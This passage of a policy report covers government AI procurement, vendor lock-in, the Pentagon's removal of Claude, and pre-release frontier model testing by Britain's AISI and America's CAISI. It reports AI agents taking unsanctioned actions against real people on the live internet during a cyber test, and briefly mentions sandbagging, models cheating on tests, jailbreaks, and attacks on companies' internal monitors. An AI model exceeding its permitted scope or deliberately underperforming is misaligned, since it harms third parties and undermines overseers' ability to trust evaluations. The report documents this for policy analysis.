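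At £120,000 per employee, the change costs about £245,000. That is also how much extra a vendor can charge over the contract before leaving becomes worthwhile. Over a three-year contract, it comes to about £82,000 a year. In a department with 10,000 users, this is 68p per user a month, so a rival that charged £1 less would be worth switching to. With 1,000 users, it is £6.80 per user a month, so the existing vendor could charge £6 more than its rivals and still keep the customer.

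A small agency with many applications is therefore easier to lock in than a large one, and it has less bargaining power. It can reduce the problem by building fewer applications or sharing them with similar bodies.

Some applications need more care than others. If five of the 30 affect people's benefits or safety, the department could spend the full 15 days on each of those and three days on each of the rest, which would cut the total from 450 days to 150. Three days is realistic only if the department has kept its test questions and can run most of them automatically.

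Deadlines matter as much as cost. A department that had to leave within 180 calendar days would have about 125 working days, so it would need four people working full time to finish the 450 days of work. If only one person understood the applications, it would miss the deadline by more than a year.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A contract also settles what the buyer may use a model for. In 2026 a disagreement over permitted uses led the Defense Department to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The department used Claude in classified work, including in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs.

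Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on a later court opinion, describes how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th.

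President Trump then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March his chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, because a model might shut down unexpectedly during one. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. They were also arguing about who decides how the model is used. A customer that relies on a model wants to know that the supplier can't limit its use later, while a supplier may want some control over how customers use a product it understands better than they do.

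Leaving Anthropic took the Pentagon longer than the planned 180 days, which ran out at the beginning of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had been moved, and Maven had been moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean news item, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

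The removal took about seven months, even with the defense secretary's personal backing and some of the largest AI companies competing to supply the replacement, advantages an ordinary agency would not have. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he gave no test results and was defending his own department's decision.

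Anthropic depended on the government as well. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned share sale. Hegseth had also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. A city council that dislikes a vendor's usage policy can negotiate or leave, but it can't drive away the vendor's other customers.

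Two courts have reached different conclusions. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of Hegseth's two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. The majority thought his concern about restricted models was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

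On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse expected it to do so, because since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

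Whatever the court decides in this dispute, other agencies should compare a vendor's usage policy with their own plans before building anything on the model, and the contract should keep that policy unchanged for the whole term. M-25-22 would not have helped the Pentagon with its classified systems, because OMB exempts national security systems from it.

Michael's remedy was to use several models, which works but costs money. If the department with 30 applications kept a second model ready for all of them, it would have to do the 450 days of work twice. Doing this for only the five most important applications, which the department couldn't do without while it moved the rest, would add 75 days.

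### When an in-house tool is hard to leave

Building a tool in-house removes the application vendor, but most of the other causes of lock-in remain. The agency still has instructions written for one company's model and a security approval that covers one way of running it. If all 30 applications in the example were built in-house, retesting them would take just as long.

An open-weight model protects the agency from a company that withdraws a model or changes its usage policy for an online service. But the agency can still become dependent on a particular model if it trains that model further on its own records, because the training doesn't carry over to the next one. The agency has to keep the training examples and a record of how it used them so that it can repeat the training.

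In-house tools can also depend on one or two people. When the only engineer who understands a tool resigns, the agency may keep using an old version because nobody dares to change it. A vendor's staff leave too, but the vendor has a contract to fulfil and other customers who need the same software.

Users of another government team's tool may have less protection than a vendor's customers. A commercial contract can require notice of closure and help moving to another tool, but a department often has no contract with the central unit whose tool it uses. When the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, users got three weeks' notice and no export tool, which a good vendor contract would have prevented.

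A unit that builds a shared tool can offer its users the terms it would demand from a company. It could promise six months' notice of closure, an export in a standard format, and written instructions for another team to run the code. It should also show users the test results for each new version. If it publishes the code early enough for users to learn it, some of them could keep the tool running themselves, as the Department for Business and Trade did with Redbox.

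## Getting access to frontier models before release

A public body that buys an AI system can write testing rights into the contract. A government that wants to examine a frontier model before release usually has no such contract, because the developer isn't selling the model yet. It has to rely on the developer's goodwill, a voluntary agreement or the law. During 2026 the US government repeatedly changed who could see unreleased models, and Britain lost and regained access without changing its own policy.

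### How an evaluation runs

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute described its procedure in detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its tests have become much harder since then, but the paper is still a useful guide to the order of the work.

AISI and the developer first have to agree terms. The developer wants its trade secrets protected, and AISI wants guarantees such as a promise that the company won't log the test questions, since it could train its next model on them. AISI gives each company and each exercise a code name, and only staff who need the details of a test can see them.

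It can't test every model, so it looks for those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judges this partly by the computing power used in training, and admits that this method could miss some dangerous models.

Before the model arrives, the team writes the tests, decides how to score them and outlines the report. It also runs the tests on existing models, and sometimes on people, so that it can compare the new model's scores with theirs. This saves time later, when the developer may be about to release the model.

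AISI asks for both the version of a model that the public will get and a helpful-only version. It also wants to switch filters on and off, train the model further on chosen data, and talk to the engineers who know the model best.

The time allowed determines how much testing AISI can do. In 2024 it was piloting three tiers of testing, and a worrying result in one tier would lead to testing in the next.

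| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests in many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailor prompts to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards, bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes run experiments with human volunteers | Several weeks |

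Testing a model at all three tiers could easily take more than a month. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so it could have done little beyond the light tier. Evaluators can gain time by doing most of the testing on an earlier version of the model, but in 2024 nobody knew how similar the two versions had to be for the results to carry over.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) starts its chemistry and biology testing with two private question sets covering general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. A second AI model marks the open-ended answers using experts' marking guides, and AISI calibrates this model against human experts' scores. Specialists averaged 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. AISI reported that by December 2025 frontier models had far surpassed people with doctorates in biology and were catching up fast in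 chemistry.

AISI can measure uplift, which a high automated score doesn't show, by comparing volunteers who use the model with others who have ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, so AISI uses them to learn what automated score should cause concern.

Cyber tests are easier to score automatically. AISI hides a piece of text, called a flag, inside a computer system that has a weakness. If a model returns the flag, it must have broken into the system, unless it found a way to cheat.

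Testers also attack the safeguards on the version meant for the public, looking for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In July it reported early results from attacking the monitors that frontier companies run internally.

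AISI then tells the developer what it found, ideally early enough for the company to fix problems before release. It tries to explain each flaw without revealing its full testing method. The company decides what to do. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies improved their security after research by the American and British institutes. These results are useful, but both developers were willing to make the changes.

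The last decision is whether to publish the results. AISI publishes some, and its account of Claude Mythos Preview is one of the most informative.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers only one of the subjects the institute tests, but gives enough detail for an outsider to judge the results.

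Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps across several machines, so AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

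Some features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. The network had no staff defending it and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

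The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to those systems, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would attack the control systems themselves.

About a month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from the earlier version's 3 successes on The Last Ones to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

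The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* that the latest models had by then become too capable for AISI's test environment. AISI plans new simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. A government that stopped building tests after getting access to the models would soon have no tests that could distinguish the strongest ones.

### When a test escapes

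Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI gave AI agents running on several models a hacking challenge that involved GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took some. AISI was testing both in configurations that the companies don't sell.

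The agents had internet access because AISI wanted them to have a real attacker's tools. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and got help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main adviser on computer security. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It was ready to resume most of the work by the end of September, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

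AISI had the models and some of the most experienced staff in any government, but for several weeks it couldn't safely run some of its most important tests. Before handing over a version of a model with fewer safeguards, a developer also has reason to ask how a government will contain it. AISI published an account of the incident, which gave other testers a chance to avoid the same mistake.

### Access by goodwill

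AISI gets unreleased models because their developers agree to provide them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to pass legislation before AISI could demand them.

Developers have several reasons to give AISI access to their models before release. AISI finds flaws at no charge, and its staff can draw on intelligence about attackers that a company can't get elsewhere. A company may also want a good relationship with a government that buys its products. These reasons are persuasive while the developer is free to choose, but weak if another government asks it not to cooperate.

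The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to want to become a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes to work with companies on good practice that could later become technical standards. This may help keep them willing to share models before release, since a developer has more reason to be careful about what it shows a body that can punish it.

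The government's warnings have become more serious. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. Unless such an agreement led to legislation, AISI would still have to ask developers for access to their models before release.

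### Access by voluntary agreement

The American centre, CAISI, has written agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day.

NIST says the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from elsewhere in government can take part.

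An agreement makes clear what each side expects, so they don't have to negotiate from scratch for every model, but it is still voluntary. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided access to major new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

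On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second, narrower voluntary scheme for models that are unusually good at cyber operations. Agencies were to develop a classified set of tests and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers would then be asked to let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

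The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may come weeks before a public one. That is close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. AISI's light and standard tiers would usually fit into that time, but a full elevated test might not.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American networks, has a leading role in the scheme. It shares the job of setting the threshold with the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), but the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

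The order does not require developers to get a license. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that do take part may face harder questions about their training data and their own test results. The order gave several agencies extra work but no new money.

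### Access by law

The European Union is the only one of the three with a law written for this purpose. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. It can require access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts as evaluators. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

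Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU's recent postponement of rules for high-risk systems concerns a different part of the law. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used its power to evaluate a model. The office has had this power for only four months and would have little reason to announce an investigation while still collecting evidence.

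This power also has limits for pre-release testing. The Act doesn't require a developer to get approval before putting a model on sale, and its duties apply to models on the EU market. If a company offers a model only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office probably can't demand access to it. The EU has more formal authority over developers than Britain does, but AISI has much more experience with unreleased models.

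### The June suspension

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a release without using any of these evaluation schemes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a more restricted model. Within days, Anthropic withdrew access to both after the Commerce Department issued a directive that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called rare.

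*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one speaker said President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. That is too little time to notify customers, let alone help a public body move its work to another model.

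A British minister told the same debate that AISI was among only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, and had used that access to identify risks (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain therefore had early access and people who could use it, but neither gave it any say in whether British customers could keep the model. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the decision caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States.

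CAISI had apparently tested the model only days earlier, but it wasn't much better placed. The Commerce Department had the authority, and a small centre within it had the technical knowledge. An official can order a suspension without understanding a model very well, but a good evaluation should make it easier to choose the right model to suspend and to know what the developer would have to change before the model could return.

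The ban on foreign access did not block AISI's access for long. By late July, the institute was testing Mythos 5 in the challenge that went wrong.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

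OpenAI went along with the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. The White House had already previewed what GPT-5.6 could do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to make sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved it.

The process was voluntary, so "approved" is a strong word for it, but OpenAI had good reason to treat a request almost as an order. It had just seen the government make a competitor withdraw two products. The government may not need a licensing law if companies expect it to act anyway, but a law would at least specify what standard a model has to meet, who decides and how a developer can appeal. OpenAI had to work these out through conversations with officials.

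### The August framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to define a covered frontier model and write the voluntary framework. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported.

While the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check which agency gets a model first, how long the agency keeps it, or what happens after a bad result. Developers that have seen the framework can plan for it, but a new company may not know that it is building something the government would want to see.

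The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. One practical reason is that governments don't need an agreement to test a model they can download. Several of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to send them to Washington for review.

Testing before release would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. A developer can put a closed model back behind a filter, as happened in an extreme form with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI found in July that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a 30-day review of a closed model mainly gives defenders extra time to prepare, since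 similar abilities may be free to download within half a year.

### What the American centre still publishes

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI because of national security concerns. The centre had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it continue where possible.

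The halt was only partial. The centre has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the newspaper's report. The assessment is on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. In July the American and British institutes jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

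In late 2024 the same two institutes published joint evaluations of unreleased American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 2026 joint report covered a model anybody could download. These few examples don't prove a policy, but they fit the reported instructions. The American centre seems free to publicise the weaknesses of foreign models, while it keeps what it learns about unreleased American ones inside the government.

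The centre still has its agreements and its technical teams. NIST says the centre's role includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The role also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so staff who find a serious flaw in an American model work for a body that also has to defend American models abroad. In June they had the access and skill to find such flaws, but they no longer controlled what happened to their results.

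### Britain's month without new models

Britain's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

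On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies." The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

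There is a reasonable case for testing at home first, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive, and each extra organisation that holds it adds to the risk of a leak. But the policy had not previously stopped AISI from getting Anthropic's models before release. The delay also hurt the United States, since developers' safety documents suggest that AISI was finding more flaws than CAISI.

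The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, the Telegraph reported. The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which described the reversal as a softer line on international safety work. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted at least 32 days if counted from 9 September, when Mythos 5.1 was already out without a British test. It wasn't complete, because AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the dispute.

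AISI lost access because a foreign government had more influence over the developers than the British government did. AISI had the same staff and tests at the end of September as in June, and it had broken no agreement. More money or better engineers would not have prevented the loss. A British law requiring developers to submit their models might have helped, but a company facing a British legal duty and a conflicting American request could launch in Britain later, or not at all.

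The dispute also overlapped with a pause in AISI's highest-risk cyber tests. If Anthropic had submitted Mythos 5.1 in early September, AISI could still have tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in chemistry and biology, but probably not its most dangerous hacking abilities.

### Secrecy and publication

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. Other people can use a detailed account of a successful jailbreak to repeat it. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. Companies are also likely to show more to a tester that keeps commercial secrets, particularly in the weeks before a launch, when a leaked score could help a competitor.

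Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a company to train its model to score just below the level that would bring a 30-day review. AISI has studied a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

One reason to publish test results is that others can use them. Budd argued that public findings help researchers and the organisations that build AI tests, and help businesses avoid unsafe foreign models. AISI's Mythos Preview report ended with advice for organisations that might be attacked, including installing security updates promptly, strictly controlling who can log in, and keeping good records of activity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results, so the public can follow the general direction without learning much about any one unreleased model.

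Publication also lets outsiders check the testers' work. Anyone who reads the Mythos Preview results can see that AISI made only ten attempts and that nobody was defending the network. A minister told only that the model had taken over a company network might reach a very different conclusion. Outside checking matters more when politicians have an interest in the result. After the June suspension, a published evaluation could have shown whether Fable 5 was really more dangerous than models that stayed on sale.

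The Congressional Research Service noted that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become a target. A foreign intelligence service that broke in might learn the weaknesses of several companies' models at once.

Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately whether to publish each kind of information. They can publish scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the limits of the test, as AISI did for Mythos Preview, while withholding the questions and working attacks. If a result would reveal a flaw, they can delay publishing it until the developer has fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do with software.

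The classified threshold is harder to handle this way. The government could publish the kinds of ability the threshold covers and let a few members of Congress with security clearance see the exact figures. The developer needs more than that, because if the NSA's director decides not to share an assessment, the company may learn that its model is too dangerous to release but not what to fix.

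## Does building in-house help a state oversee frontier developers?

AISI's loss of early access in September 2026 showed that technical skill alone doesn't give a state control over developers. But a state without that skill can do little with any access it gets. Supporters of in-house AI argue that a government acquires the skill by building AI itself.

Supporters of building in-house argue, at their strongest, that a government that builds and runs its own AI employs engineers who have watched models fail and won't accept a vague explanation from a developer, whereas a government that buys everything has to learn about AI from the companies it is supposed to oversee. They add that the government can move some of its engineers into an evaluation office and reuse their test software and secure computers there. Because it can manage without any one company's products, they argue, it is also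 freer to insist on access or to punish a company that refuses.

Building in-house could help a state oversee frontier developers through learning, staff, tools and bargaining power. Each of these mechanisms could work without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Learning by doing

The theory comes from research on companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

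A firm's own research produces new results and helps its staff understand other people's. To test this, Cohen and Levinthal examined American firms' research spending as a share of sales. Spending varied with how hard it was to learn from outsiders in each industry. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more where more knowledge leaked to rivals. Leaks make a firm's own discoveries less profitable, which should discourage research, so the higher spending suggests that firms do research partly to be able to use what leaks from other companies. The leak result was weaker under a second statistical method, and the study measured what firms spent, not how well they judged outside technology.

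Two other parts of the theory seem to favour building early. Cohen and Levinthal thought that firms could buy only some of their absorptive capacity by hiring staff or consultants, because newcomers need time to learn how the organisation works. They also described "lockout", in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and then can't recognise the signs that it should return. By the time it does, catching up costs more. AI is moving fast enough for lockout to be a danger to a government that waits.

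The economists Mazzucato and Collington make a similar argument about governments and consultants in *The Big Con*. Radanović (2024), in *Book Review*, describes their central worry as what happens to an organisation's brain when someone else is "doing the doing". In their own summary of the book, *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* (Social Europe, 2023), they write that agencies which outsource everything can't develop the skills they need for new problems. They cite France, which relied heavily on consultancies for its Covid vaccination drive. By early January 2021 it had given 5,000 doses, while Germany had given 316,000. France may have started slowly for other reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence about consultants. Their argument is also about advice and management, and a government could outsource less of both while still buying all its software.

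Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm gains absorptive capacity as a by-product of routine work only when the knowledge it wants is closely related to that work. If the knowledge is unrelated, the firm has to make a separate effort to acquire it. Whether building in-house helps with oversight therefore depends on how closely a government's AI projects resemble the testing of frontier models.

### How close the two jobs are

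A team that builds a chat tool on a company's model learns how to search documents, what the model costs to run and what officials ask it. This knowledge is only distantly related to AISI's work on dangerous capabilities, by Cohen and Levinthal's test.

Building more tools of the same kind may not help a state oversee frontier developers. Cohen and Levinthal warn that an organisation that learns by doing gets better at what it already does but doesn't gain the varied knowledge it needs to do something new. For example, a unit that has built ten document tools will probably build the next one faster without learning any more about cyberattacks.

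Supporters of building can reasonably reply that governments are moving from chat tools to agents, and that office agents can fail in ways frontier testers also see. An engineer who has learned to check an agent's work instead of trusting its report has a habit that frontier testers need when models cheat on tests. Engineers who run open-weight models themselves learn more, such as how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. The team that trained Switzerland's Apertus is probably the best prepared to question a developer about training.

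People can also find serious faults in frontier models without building anything like them. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had got detailed attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safety guardrails. GAO is an audit agency that routinely checks whether things work as promised. But judging whether those plans were viable required knowledge of attacks more than knowledge of AI.

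### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are far removed from an AI team's daily work. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude could give away dangerous information. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

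NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, and Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier.

NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of them from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

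In this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2% correctly. These figures also reveal the mix of conversations in the test. All the errors were missed harmful conversations, so:

share of harmful conversations = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Real users hardly ever ask how to build a nuclear weapon, so false alarms matter far more in practice than they did in the test. If the test contained 100 harmless conversations, the classifier could flag none of them and still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate were 1% and one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct alarm.

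The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second step, in which software summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

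Building government chatbots would not have produced NNSA's list, which is a fair objection to the argument for building in-house. But the case fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity well. NNSA could recognise a dangerous answer because the government does its nuclear weapons work with its own specialists and laboratories, which gave it absorptive capacity in physics, the field where it needed it. A government worried about AI and biology may likewise gain more by keeping its public laboratories strong than by hiring more chatbot engineers.

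Staff who build AI in-house could still have helped evaluate the classifier, because working out what "96% accuracy" means for rare events takes the same statistics as testing a benefits tool. NNSA could check the labels on invented conversations, but only Anthropic could see how the classifier performed on real ones.

### Where the evaluators came from

Britain developed its AI builders and evaluators at the same time, whereas one would expect the builders to come first if building created the pool of people for oversight. In June 2023 the science department had a single AI researcher, according to the first chair of what became the AI Security Institute. Less than a year later the institute had recruited more than 30 technical researchers from around the world. The Incubator for AI began work only in late 2023, so it can't have trained them.

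The incubator could have supplied AISI with staff since then. In July 2026 it had about 60 staff, most of them hired from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. The page lists places where former staff now work, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the health service and the Ministry of Justice. AISI is not on the list. The page is a recruitment pitch, not a staff record, so one or two people may well have moved to AISI without being listed. But it shows that some of the engineers who learned about government at public expense now work for companies whose models AISI tests.

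The best example of someone moving from AI work inside government to evaluating AI comes from the intelligence services. Transformer reported that the interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), appointed in September 2025, was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. He presumably brought experience of using AI in government, and contacts that an outsider would take years to make. But he is only one person, and an intelligence agency's work on AI is very different from building a tool that sorts replies to public consultations.

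Builders and evaluators also compete for staff, mainly software engineers and evaluation specialists. If the incubator lent ten people to AISI, it would lose about a sixth of its team. Building in-house could also help both recruit, because more public AI jobs might make a government career seem normal to engineers. This is plausible, but no one has published figures to test it.

A simpler explanation is that evaluators appear when governments pay for them. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that evaluation capacity follows funded demand. They counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Governments there used plenty of AI, but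 this did not produce evaluators. Both write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in more funding for them. Still, AISI's early growth fits their explanation, since people applied when ministers created well-funded jobs testing frontier models.

### Which way the tools travelled

Test software is the easiest thing for one government team to share with another, and AISI has shared a lot of it. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, released Inspect, which runs a set of tasks on a model, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs. Users can now choose from more than 200 ready-made tests in subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

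The same announcement is the most direct official link between Britain's builders and its evaluators. It said the institute, the Incubator for AI and 10 Downing Street would bring together AI experts to develop open-source safety tools. Details were to follow, so the announcement is evidence only of a plan.

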